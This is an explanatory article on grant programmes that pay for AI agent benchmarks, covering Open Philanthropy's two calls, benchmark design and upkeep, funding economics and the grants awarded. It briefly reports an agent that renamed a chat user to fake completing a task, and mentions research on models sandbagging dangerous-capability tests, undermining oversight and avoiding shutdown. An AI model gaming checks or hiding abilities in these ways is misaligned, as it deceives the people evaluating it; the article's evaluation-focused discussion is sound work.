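# Grant Programmes for Building AI Agent Benchmarks

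## What an agent benchmark is and who pays for one

An agent benchmark is a standard test of what an AI agent can do. It has a fixed set of tasks, a computer environment where agents attempt them, a scoring procedure and, usually, the scores of a few existing agents for comparison. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they launch models, and governments increasingly rely on them in regulation. Building a benchmark takes skilled people months, and most builders release the result for free. Since 2023, foundations, public agencies and a few companies have run grant programmes to pay for the work. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, published a call for proposals in November 2023 and closed it in July 2024, after making $25 million in grants.

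That call also gives a usable definition of an agent. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with a program that carries out the actions the model selects, for example in a web browser or a terminal, and returns the results to it. The model then selects its next action, and this loop may run for dozens or hundreds of steps. While a chatbot can draft a Python script, an agent can also run it, read the error message and try again.

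### One task, taken apart

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) used an Open Philanthropy grant to build *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark of 175 tasks set in a fictional software firm. One task goes as follows.

The agent receives an instruction in ordinary English to manage a "sprint", a fixed period of work, for a database project called RisingWave. It has to move unfinished items to the next sprint, notify the people responsible for them, run a script that measures how much of the code the project's tests cover, upload a summary report, and revise it after feedback from the project manager.

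The environment simulates an office network with four open-source programs, for code, task tracking, files and chat, which the research team filled with mock company data. A second language model plays the colleagues, including the project manager. The programs and their data run on the tester's own machines and can be reset, so two laboratories can start from the same state months apart. The colleagues, however, run on a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model that the tester accesses through its maker, Anthropic, and pays for by the amount of text.

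At each step the agent's model receives the history so far and the latest result, and replies with a shell command, some Python code or a browser action. When the agent stops, the scorer takes over. It divides the task into checkpoints worth eight points in all. In the run that Xu and colleagues use as their example, the agent moved the items (2 of 2 points) and sent the notifications (1 of 1). It then downloaded the code but failed to run the coverage script (1 of 2) and never got to the report or the feedback (0 of 3). That makes four points of eight, but the score is not 50%. Half of the marks depend on the share of points earned and the other half on finishing everything:

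score = 0.5 × (4/8) + 0.5 × 0 = 25%

An agent that missed a single point out of the eight would still get less than 44%.

Most of the checks are short programs that inspect what the agent left behind, though 51 of the 175 tasks also use a language model as a grader. Writing these checks is harder than writing an answer key. On one task, an agent could not find the right person on the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. A check that looked only at the recipient's name would have counted that as a success.

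The last component is the baseline, the results of existing agents at the time of release. The best agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks at a cost of more than $4 each. These scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to today's agents, but one comparison among them is more durable. The same model, GPT-4o, finished 8.6% of the tasks in one agent program and 4.0% in another, so a score depends on both the model and the program. Xu and colleagues also wanted a human baseline but lacked the resources for one, so readers can't tell how an office worker would have done on the same 175 tasks.

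### From design to retirement

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers for *BetterBench* (2024), which divides a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement.

In the design stage, the builders decide which ability to measure and which tasks would reveal it. TheAgentCompany started from a US Department of Labor database of occupations and estimated each one's economic weight by multiplying headcount by median pay. People who know the work then have to write the tasks. For TheAgentCompany, this took 20 students, engineers and project managers more than two months and about 3,000 hours, or roughly 17 hours a task, including testing. Each task's author had to produce screenshots proving that a correct attempt earned full marks, lead authors reviewed the code, and someone who had written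 none of the tasks rechecked the points.

After release, other people start to depend on the benchmark. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reused the simulated office from *TheAgentCompany* to test agents with a much larger set of tools. AI companies put scores in their launch announcements. Users also find mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found faults that distort performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms.

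Upkeep is the work that keeps a released benchmark correct, runnable and informative. It includes fixing tasks and scorers, updating the software the benchmark depends on, answering users and adding harder tasks. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, corrected 28 tasks. Many teams skip even simpler work. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined, 17 came without an easy script for reproducing their published results.

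Even a benchmark without errors wears out, through saturation: the best systems come to score so high that it no longer separates them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this as a formula for how much one task contributes to telling systems apart:

contribution = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the task and c is the ability of the best current systems. The function φ peaks when the two are equal and falls off on either side, because a task that every system passes or every system fails does not show which systems are better. The last term, z, is the task's exposure, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the task leaks into training data or as developers tune their systems to it. With a fixed set of tasks, θ stays the same while c rises, and the tasks' contributions shrink one after another. Reuel and colleagues note that some benchmarks have saturated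 within months of release. Once a benchmark saturates, its builders can add harder tasks or retire it. Retiring it properly means marking it as retired, archiving it and pointing users to a successor.

A project grant normally covers a benchmark only until its release. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for a suite of tasks and the results of baseline agents, both of which exist by the day of publication, from projects lasting six months to two years. Researchers often treat release as the end of development too. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) sets out five phases of development, the last of which is release. Funding therefore tends to stop at about the time upkeep begins. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is an exception, since a grant programme directly supported the repairs made in that version.

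### Why the market underpays

AI developers use benchmarks most and have plenty of money, so they could in principle pay for them. Esposito and Zhang explain why they don't by treating an open benchmark as a public good. One laboratory's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others, and nobody can stop those who haven't paid from using it.

In their model, V(B) is the value to society of a benchmark with validity B, and C(I) is the cost of investing I in it. Someone acting for society as a whole would go on investing until the next bit of work cost as much as it was worth:

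V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer collects only a fraction α of the value, with α somewhere between 0 and 1, and so stops when

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Because α is less than 1, the producer stops sooner. Suppose another round of error-checking would cost $40,000 and be worth a total of $100,000 to the people who rely on the scores. A producer who captures a quarter of that value would gain only $25,000, so they would leave the errors in. The same reasoning applies each time the benchmark needs new tasks, which become more expensive as AI improves because fewer people can write problems that the best systems fail.

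Esposito and Zhang do not measure α, and how small it is in practice remains an open question. Their data come from micro1, a company that places professionals in AI training and evaluation work, and show that experts earn more for harder tasks. This supports the claim about rising costs but not the one about underinvestment. The argument also does not imply that nobody will build benchmarks without a grant. Academics get publications and reputation from building them, though they get far more credit for the first release than for the third round of corrections.

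A builder could also raise α by keeping the tasks private and charging for access. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that paywalled tests exclude people and depend on their owners' continued goodwill. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping live tasks secret but opening the procedures to inspection, with public or near-public funding.

Much of the money developers spend on benchmarks goes toward getting high scores. According to *Benchmarking is Broken*, companies have reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, useful for attracting customers and investors. No rule requires developers to explain why they reported one test and left out another.

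*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents how a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of models, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". These episodes show companies choosing among scores. A company that paid for a test might also tilt the choice of tasks towards its own strengths. Esposito and Zhang model this incentive but don't document a case. The risk is still plausible, and it is a good reason to want some of the money to come from people who don't sell models.

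*More than Marketing?* (2024) traces today's benchmarks partly to the 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a standard evaluation of speech-to-text systems. Researchers could then measure their progress as often as they liked, and the field grew.

### Five ways of paying

Funders can pay for a benchmark in several ways, and the differences are clearest when a project fails, such as when a team sets out to build a benchmark of office tasks but never gets its scorers to work.

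A project grant gives a team money for a defined project and period, up front or in instalments, before anyone knows whether the benchmark will work. If it fails, the funder bears most of the loss. Core funding pays an organisation's running costs on a regular schedule without tying the money to a project. The funder again bears the loss, though it may never have chosen to support the benchmark, but the organisation can assign staff to fix the benchmark whenever it needs repair.

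Under a contract, the buyer specifies a product and pays on delivery or at agreed stages. The team then has to absorb the overrun, although the buyer still carries the risk of having ordered the wrong thing. A bounty is a payment for each piece of work that meets a published specification. If the funder had offered a bounty for each working task, it would owe this team nothing. A prize also pays after the work is done, but only for the best entries, so a team can build a sound benchmark and still recover none of its costs. Real schemes mix these arrangements. For example, a grant whose second instalment depends on a milestone works partly like a contract.

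### The funders

Open Philanthropy became interested in agent benchmarks because experts disagreed about AI's likely effects. Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, wrote that some expected AI to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within decades while others expected a modest effect, and she hoped that better tests would show who was right. The foundation opened a second call in February 2025. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which announced the call, lists the quick saturation of existing benchmarks as one of the reasons for it.

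The British government funds this work through two bodies. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models itself and also pays outside teams to write evaluations. Innovate UK, the state's innovation agency, funds companies. Its competition, *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, requires participants to exploit their results from or in the UK. According to a third-party listing by Startup Networks, the competition aims to grow the AI industry. The competition covers datasets as well as benchmarks and is not limited to agents.

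Among private donors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made grants to open-source developers. Its *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* lists the teams behind ARC-AGI and SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, among the recipients. Snorkel AI, which sells training and evaluation data to AI laboratories, started its own grant programme in February 2026. According to Snorkel AI (2026), the programme had drawn hundreds of applications by July and supported the Terminal-Bench repairs.

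| Opened | Grant programme | Money and scope |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy, benchmarks for LLM agents | $25 million awarded by July 2024 |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations | Benchmarks for catastrophic risks, research on evaluation methods, access for outside testers |
| 2025 | a16z, open-source AI grants | SWE-bench and ARC Prize among several recipients |
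| February 2026 | Snorkel AI, Open Benchmarks Grants | $3 million, raised to $30 million on 7 October 2026 |
| April 2026 | Innovate UK, Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets | Up to £4.5 million according to Startup Networks; projects costing £500,000 to £750,000 |

The two largest figures in the table are not directly comparable. Open Philanthropy has awarded $25 million in money, whereas Snorkel AI has committed $30 million to its *Open Benchmarks Grants*, which include the labour of its own experts and engineers and computing credits from its partners.

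## How Open Philanthropy's two calls specified what to build

A funder that pays in advance has to describe a benchmark before anyone has built it. Open Philanthropy did this in two calls. In November 2023 it wanted to know how close agents were to doing important work of any kind, and in February 2025 whether they could contribute to a catastrophe. Both calls describe in great detail what a good test looks like on the day of its release, but neither requires anyone to maintain it afterwards.

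### Why existing tests could not settle the argument

The 2023 call starts from the disagreement among experts that had drawn Open Philanthropy to agent benchmarks. Some expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years, while the computer scientist Andrew Ng put human-level AI 30 to 50 years away. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks couldn't show who was right.

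In late 2022, subject experts and forecasters debated the risks of AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The most worried third gave a median 7.5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet the two groups made almost identical benchmark forecasts. Both expected the best system of 2030 to score about 87% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 89% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Scores matching these forecasts would therefore give neither group a reason to change its view of the risk.

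A follow-up study found a question that did divide them. Would a testing project conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild"? The worried group's median was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%. Bayes' rule shows why this kind of question is more useful:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the worried are right) / P(result if the sceptics are right)

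For the MATH forecast the fraction is about 1, so the odds stay where they were. If we simplify by letting the two medians on the harder question stand for two rival theories, a "yes" would multiply the odds by 28.3, and someone who started at 50% would end up 97% confident in the worried view. A "no" would multiply the odds by 0.72 (0.717/0.99) and leave the same person at 42%. With these numbers, passing the test would be strong evidence for the worried view, but failing it would be only weak evidence against it. Open Philanthropy also wanted low scores on its benchmarks to calm the people who were most worried, which is harder to achieve.

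Most benchmarks in 2023 consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot. Some agent benchmarks used text adventures or video games, which made it hard to tell what a high-scoring agent could do in an office. Others used realistic but simple errands, such as looking something up on a website. An agent could do all of these perfectly whether it was far from being able to do someone's job or quite close. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would help predict whether agents could take over professions employing a large share of workers, cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, or greatly speed up research and development, especially in AI.

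### Who could apply, and for what

Anyone could apply, including academics, nonprofits, individuals and companies, though grants to companies involved more legal work. The tasks had to make the agent act on an outside environment, such as a virtual machine, the live internet or people. One task the foundation imagined was to prepare a nice meal for four, including one vegetarian, on a budget and within two hours. The agent would have to order ingredients online, then hire and instruct a cook.

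Applicants could not use the money mainly to build a better agent, although a team might improve one incidentally while producing its baselines. They also could not propose a test for a "raw" language model that only writes an answer to a prompt. This restriction concerned the system being tested more than the questions, so a new set of mathematics problems would qualify if the team used it to test an agent with access to a code interpreter.

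The foundation also excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, including tests using "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. It wanted to know how well an agent performs when it doesn't refuse. Some researchers had objected that an easily tricked agent has little commercial use, so resistance to trickery is part of real-world ability. Open Philanthropy found this plausible and allowed benchmarks to test such resistance as one skill among others, for example in a task to make money trading cryptocurrency online, where other people would presumably try to cheat the agent.

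In April 2024 the foundation clarified that tests of models' ethics or fairness, and tools for socially useful purposes, were also ineligible. The jailbreak exclusion had already appeared in *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for a webinar the foundation held for applicants on 29 November 2023.

Coefficient Giving's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs* covered other ways to find out what agents will do to the world, including field trials, surveys and expert forecasts. It lists projects such as randomised trials of whether AI makes workers faster, polls of users, and interviews with the people deploying agents. The call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, less than a twelfth of the $25 million that went to benchmarks. The foundation had told applicants to prefer the benchmark call if their idea fitted both, and warned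 that it was more likely to reject proposals under the broader one.

### The three Cs

Open Philanthropy ranked proposals by three properties it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale. A task from an early agent test by Kinniment and colleagues (2023), which the call cites several times, illustrates all three. The task was to "phish" a volunteer, or trick them with a fraudulent message. An agent built on GPT-4 researched its target online and wrote a reasonable email, but then made a web page that didn't look convincing.

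Construct validity is how closely a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology. A survey that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, for example, will mismeasure well-being because some unhappy people will answer "very" to make a good impression. Phishing tasks meet this criterion well because real criminals carry out phishing with much the same tools. Chess is a poor fit, since there's no obvious way to get from a chess rating to an effect on the economy. The foundation was open to games in principle but held them to a higher standard, and preferred tasks that come up in real professions.

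Open Philanthropy wanted the scores to reflect how much agents would affect the world in the near future, which is hard for a test to measure. An agent might do a company's accounts perfectly and still have little effect for years because the company's auditors won't accept its work. Even a very realistic benchmark measures only the agent's ability, so someone still has to forecast how much effect that ability will have.

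A task is consequential if an agent's ability to do it would matter a great deal. The call's most extreme example was AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. The practical threshold was lower, with at least one task that should take a typical expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession a few hours or more. The foundation considered the hardest tasks in the phishing agent's suite to be at the right level. WebArena, a test of agents on simulated websites, includes finding the café nearest to a university library, which falls far short of the threshold. Most tasks in a suite could still be short and simple, and the foundation reserved the right to fund some benchmarks with no task at the threshold if the applications were disappointing.

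The continuous scale was meant to prevent surprises. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, which makes a benchmark a poor early warning. Kinniment and colleagues had graded the phishing attempt as complete, partially complete or incomplete, although an agent might take hundreds of actions on one of their harder tasks. Open Philanthropy suggested finer measures:

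- experts could rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came;
- a person could help whenever the agent got stuck, and count the number of times;
- the agent could start with part of the job already done;
- the suite could include the smaller jobs inside the big one as separate tasks, such as researching a person or copying a login page.

Another option was to choose tasks with no natural ceiling, such as making a piece of software run better. The foundation said it wasn't sure how to achieve a continuous scale. Partial credit helps only if the parts vary in difficulty. Otherwise, a new model could learn to do all of them at once, and the score would still jump.

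The webinar slides give series of increasingly difficult tasks that combine all three properties. In hacking, for example, the tasks might range from a standard attack on a website's database to the discovery of "zero-days", software flaws that nobody else knows about. In mathematics, they would range from school competition problems to new results fit for a journal.

### What builders could give up

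Open Philanthropy acknowledged that realistic and difficult tasks are awkward to run. It named four desirable properties that a team could give up for the sake of the three Cs.

A single benchmark task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. Scoring could be subjective, with human judges instead of automatic checks. The slides give the example of call-centre work, where whether AI has overtaken people depends on what customers prefer. Results did not have to be exactly reproducible, since people and live websites behave differently from one day to the next. A suite could have just ten or twenty tasks, while WebArena had 812.

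The last of these concessions has a statistical price. If an agent's true success rate is p and the tasks are a random sample of n from the kind of work in question, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for 812 tasks and 11 points for 20. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice as large, so a score of 50% on a 20-task benchmark is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 72%. Partial credit narrows the range somewhat. Running each task again reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but not in which tasks the builders happened to pick. At $1,000 a task, one pass through 20 tasks costs $20,000 for each model, and five passes cost $100,000.

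The trade may still be worth it, because neither camp would have learned much about the future of work from a precise measurement of how well agents find cafés. But small differences between two models on a benchmark that makes this trade mean very little, and companies often quote such differences.

### Money and selection in 2023

Grants were to be between $300,000 and $3 million, for six months to two years. They covered salaries for a team of one to ten people, office costs, contractors to produce or label data, and the computing needed to build and run baseline agents. At the upper limits, $3 million for ten people over two years works out at $150,000 per person per year, including all costs. Universities could take no more than 10% for overheads.

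Anthropic agreed to give grantees free access to its latest released model. OpenAI would consider raising usage limits or giving access to non-standard versions of its service, but it offered no free credits, so applicants had to budget for credits themselves.

An open call was unusual for Open Philanthropy, which as of April 2024 expected to find most of its grants through its own searching and networking, and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. It considered applications to the benchmark call as they came in, with no fixed closing date. It first used a longer form, then replaced it that April with an expression of interest of at most 300 words, and aimed to reply within two weeks. If staff were interested, they investigated the grant, typically for about six weeks, and the foundation's leadership then gave a conditional approval. An outside funding partner did the legal checks and paid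 the money four to six weeks later. The process relied heavily on the judgment of a few staff members. When everything went to plan, a team could receive funding a little over three months after applying, which is quick for a research grant of up to $3 million.

Ajeya Cotra led the call and oversaw the foundation's grants for research on clarifying the risks of AI. She had a personal connection to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and features prominently in the call. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which her husband, Paul Christiano, founded and used to run. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage and the history in a footnote, adding that Christiano no longer worked for either organisation. He also commented on a draft, according to the acknowledgments.

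The foundation used METR as a model in the call. It listed METR's task suite among its examples of eligible projects, recommended METR's guidance and software as the starting point, and expected most tasks in METR's standard format to qualify. None of this shows that METR or its collaborators received favourable treatment. The foundation also had an independent reason to recommend the format, since the British AI Safety Institute was using it at the time. Still, whoever writes the specification has more influence than someone who decides on a single application. The disclosure lets readers take Cotra's connection to METR into account, but the call does not describe any arrangement for Cotra to step aside when METR's interests were involved.

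### What changed in February 2025

About six months after closing the first call, the foundation opened a second, drafted mostly by Catherine Brewer with Alex Lawsen. The purpose had moved from settling an argument to supporting decisions. AI companies and governments were discussing "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to take some step, such as pausing training, if its model reaches a certain level of ability. These commitments require a way to measure that level, and Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* concluded that existing evaluations were not good enough to do so.

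Under the second call, benchmarks still had to test agents, and construct validity was still essential. But economic importance was no longer enough. Every benchmark now had to be relevant to global catastrophic risk, which the foundation defined as harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. The foundation was most interested in four abilities: doing AI research, adapting quickly to unfamiliar opponents and environments, undermining human oversight, and attacking computer systems. Teams could propose others if they explained how a catastrophe would require them. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work funded under the first call, would have been hard to justify under these rules.

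The tasks also had to be much harder. The foundation expected them to challenge world-class experts and take those experts days or more to complete. It had seen how quickly tests become too easy. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, leading models scored under 2% at its release, and OpenAI soon reported 25% for its o3 model. Newer models have long since surpassed those scores.

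Open Philanthropy also wanted the tests to be difficult so that they could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would itself be compelling evidence that a model could do serious harm. If a model fails an easy test of a dangerous ability, its developer can be fairly confident that the model lacks that ability, but a pass is much harder to interpret. For example, Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, measures skills that a serious attacker would need without testing whether an agent can find the most valuable zero-days. Open Philanthropy conceded that ruling in a risk would probably also take testing after release and close work with specialists, and that even then the evidence might not suffice.

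A test of this kind can be useless at first. Under Esposito and Zhang's formula, a task far beyond the best current systems contributes almost nothing. Gradual scoring is the obvious remedy, but the 2025 call moved it from the priorities to a list of bonuses. The foundation still accepted smaller subtasks as a way to distinguish between weak systems, as long as an agent could get a high score only by working out the steps and combining them unaided.

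The 2023 call noted that leaked tasks would be a serious problem but otherwise did little to address leaks explicitly. The second call added a requirement that builders keep a representative set of tasks private when they published the rest, and compare scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones in training.

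| | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tasks | Consequential real-world work, useful or harmful | Abilities relevant to global catastrophic risk |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Days or more for world-class experts |
| Gradual scoring | One of three priorities | Bonus |
| Private test set | No requirement | Among the necessary criteria |
| Comparison with people | No requirement | Bonus, ideally with professionals and novices |
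| Suggested software | METR's task standard | UK AISI's Inspect |
| Size of grant | $300,000 to $3 million | $200,000 to $5 million |
| Upkeep after release | No requirement | No requirement |

Benchmarks were now only one of three strands. In another, evaluation science, the foundation offered to fund research into what scores mean, including whether a cheap test can predict the result of an expensive one, and how easily a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities without anyone noticing. The call, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, also listed planning work for bounties, to be paid to outsiders who get a higher score out of a model than its maker reported. Projects in this strand did not have to concern catastrophic risks directly, provided their findings would carry over to those risks.

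The remaining strand, infrastructure and access, covered research on how much access outside testers need to a company's model, and on ways for the company to prove a test result without handing the model over. It also covered work on Inspect, UK AISI's free framework for running evaluations. A team could apply to build realistic closed environments for agents, make tools for designing automatic graders, or rewrite existing evaluations to run in Inspect.

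The second call added a stage to the selection process. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which was supposed to take an hour at most. If it succeeded, they normally filled in a full proposal, which the foundation expected to take another two to six hours. They waited up to three weeks for a response at each stage. A grant investigator then worked with the applicant on the plan and the final budget. Staff sometimes consulted outside advisers, and most unsuccessful applicants got no feedback. The call was also open for a much shorter time than the first, closing on 1 April 2025, about eight weeks after its launch.

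In a forum comment on that announcement, one reader objected that nobody could draw a conclusion relevant to a decision from tests like Cybench. He thought AI companies' safety frameworks were for show, so better inputs to them would change nothing. The poster replied that companies weren't the main audience, and that the tests were imperfect but useful stand-ins for abilities that matter in the main threats. On this view, a score is one piece of evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, though it doesn't tell anyone exactly what to do. The poster agreed that the tests would have to become harder and more robust before people could rely on them. The disagreement was about what governments and companies would do with a good measurement, which no benchmark specification can settle.

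### What the criteria mean for upkeep

Upkeep does not appear in any of the criteria, footnotes or webinar slides. Applicants did not have to name a maintainer, promise to correct faulty tasks or budget for the period after release. A two-year grant could outlast a benchmark's publication, and a team could keep some money back for upkeep, but a reviewer working from these criteria would have had no reason to prefer that team.

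Three of the four sacrifices from 2023 probably make upkeep more expensive. The first is the cost of running the benchmark. If a fault in the shared environment forces the team to rerun ten models on 20 tasks at $1,000 per run, a single correction costs $200,000, as much as the smallest grant in the 2025 call. Human grading adds to the cost because someone has to recruit and pay the judges again each time. New judges may also be stricter than the old ones, so the team has to regrade some earlier attempts to keep the scores comparable.

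Giving up exact reproducibility makes faults harder to find. In the dinner task, an agent might fail because the grocery website has redesigned its checkout, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish this from a failure by a worse agent. Teams can avoid this by hosting their own copies of websites, as TheAgentCompany did. OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate ordinary desktop software, has 31 self-hosted web environments, according to Snorkel AI. The copies change only when the team changes them, but the team has to keep all 31 working. Terminal-Bench 2.1 introduced "continuous validation" along with its corrected tasks. Ongoing checks like this are much easier when a program can run and score the tasks without human help.

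Twenty tasks are less work to maintain than 812, but each one affects the score more. One broken task out of 20 shifts the score by up to 5 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 points for one out of 812. Delaying repairs is therefore riskier for a team with few tasks.

The 2025 criteria made benchmarks somewhat easier to maintain. A benchmark that runs in a widely used framework can share fixes with others, and the infrastructure strand could pay for at least one round of upkeep in the form of porting. The change in recommended software also created some of this porting work, since a team that had adopted METR's format on the foundation's advice in 2023 might now want to move to Inspect. For as long as people use a benchmark with a private test set, someone has to store the hidden tasks securely, run new models on them and replace any that leak. Open Philanthropy made hidden tasks a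 condition of funding but did not say who would do this work after the grant ended.

### After the calls closed

On 14 April 2025 the foundation announced that it had stopped taking applications and directed later proposals on evaluations to its general call on AI governance. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for that programme covered model evaluations. Its funding terms would suit upkeep better, because a first grant of one to two years, usually at $200,000 to $2 million a year, could be renewed once the project had shown results. Established organisations could also ask for general support, a form of core funding, but had to meet a higher standard.

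That call closed too, on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it would put more staff time into finding important gaps itself. It thought further governance calls were likely but had not decided when. By September 2026 it does not appear to have opened a successor to either benchmark call, and it is unclear whether one will follow before the end of the year. Its open programme for building up the AI safety field accepts applications connected with model evaluation, but is not intended primarily for direct work such as building tests. The closest thing to a new call came from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which used a Coefficient Giving grant to offer $25,000 in prizes for ways of evaluating AI models for diplomats and national security staff, with a deadline of 1 September.

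Teams that already have a benchmark to maintain have a slight advantage over newcomers. In the governance call, Coefficient Giving advised earlier grantees to skip the application form and write directly to the person who had handled their grant.

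## The benchmarks the two calls paid for

Open Philanthropy announced its benchmark grants one at a time, in notices a few sentences long. Nineteen of them belong to the 2023 call and total $20.6 million of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy reported when it closed the call in July 2024. That leaves at least $4.4 million unaccounted for, and possibly as much as $6.2 million, because two of the grants are dated August 2024 and may not have counted towards the $25 million.

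Some of the notices come from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* also lists awards made after the second call. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, which reproduces the funder's description, attributes Tatsunori Hashimoto's Stanford grant to the 2023 call.

The table groups the nineteen grants by subject, starting with cybersecurity. A dash in the fourth column means the link between the grant and any particular benchmark is unconfirmed, though the team may well have released something.

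| Recipient and project leader | Amount | What the benchmark was to test | Confirmed result | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | Cyberattack | Cybench, August 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University, with New Foundry (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | – | Open Philanthropy |
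| Illinois (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | Hacking | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli (Paul Bricman) | $400,000 | Cyberattack | – | Open Philanthropy |
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | LAB-Bench, July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Judging, replicating and conducting research | – | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | – | Good Ventures |
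| Stanford (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $880,000 | Ideas for machine-learning research | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | $756,396 | Academic machine-learning research | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Speeding up AI research | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | – | Open Philanthropy |
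| UC Berkeley (Koushik Sen) | $739,866 | Software engineering | – | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon (Graham Neubig) | $547,452 | Office work on the web | TheAgentCompany, December 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | $517,693 | Data science | – | Open Philanthropy |
| FutureSearch | $606,600 | Forecasting geopolitical events | – | Open Philanthropy |
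| Metaculus | $532,400 | Forecasting, against people | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Forecasting | – | Open Philanthropy |

The 2023 call asked for tests of any consequential work, from accounting to crime, but most of the money went to the more dangerous kinds. Cybersecurity received 38% of the $20.6 million, AI research 19% and biology 14%. Software engineering received 9%, and office work and data science together only 5%. The second call largely formalised this pattern when it dropped economic importance as a sufficient reason for funding. It is unclear from the list of grants alone whether good proposals on ordinary professions were scarce or whether staff preferred the others.

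Half of the grants were for $800,000 or less. The smallest was $100,000, well under the call's stated minimum of $300,000, and went to a collaboration between the Forecasting Research Institute and Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. Universities received eleven of the nineteen grants and about 62% of the money.

Open Philanthropy may have assigned to the call a grant it had made two months before the call opened. When the Algorithmic Research Group received its award in August 2024, Good Ventures noted that the award followed support from September 2023. That earlier support was probably the grant to Matthew Kenney, for a project with the same purpose.

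### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to build semi-autonomous AI scientists, received its two-year grant in March 2024 and released LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, on 16 July. In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) announced 2,457 questions in eight categories and argued that most tests of AI in science measured knowledge, whereas these would measure whether a model could do the tasks that make up research.

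The categories match a molecular biologist's daily work fairly closely. A model has to find a result in a particular paper or its supplementary files, read figures and tables, look things up in biological databases, and work with DNA and protein sequences. For the questions on laboratory protocols, the builders took a published procedure, introduced a mistake, and asked which change would make the experiment work. In the hardest category, cloning scenarios, the model must plan several steps of DNA manipulation and keep track of what each produces.

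The questions are multiple-choice, and one of the options is always that the model has insufficient information to answer. This allows three separate measurements:

coverage = questions attempted / all questions

precision = correct answers / questions attempted

accuracy = correct answers / all questions = coverage × precision

Suppose one model attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right, while another attempts all 100 and also gets 45 right. Both have an accuracy of 45%, but the first has a precision of 75%. A biologist would much rather work with the first model, since a quarter of its answers are wrong, compared with more than half of the second's. FutureHouse also had human biologists answer questions, and in the first results they outscored the models in most categories.

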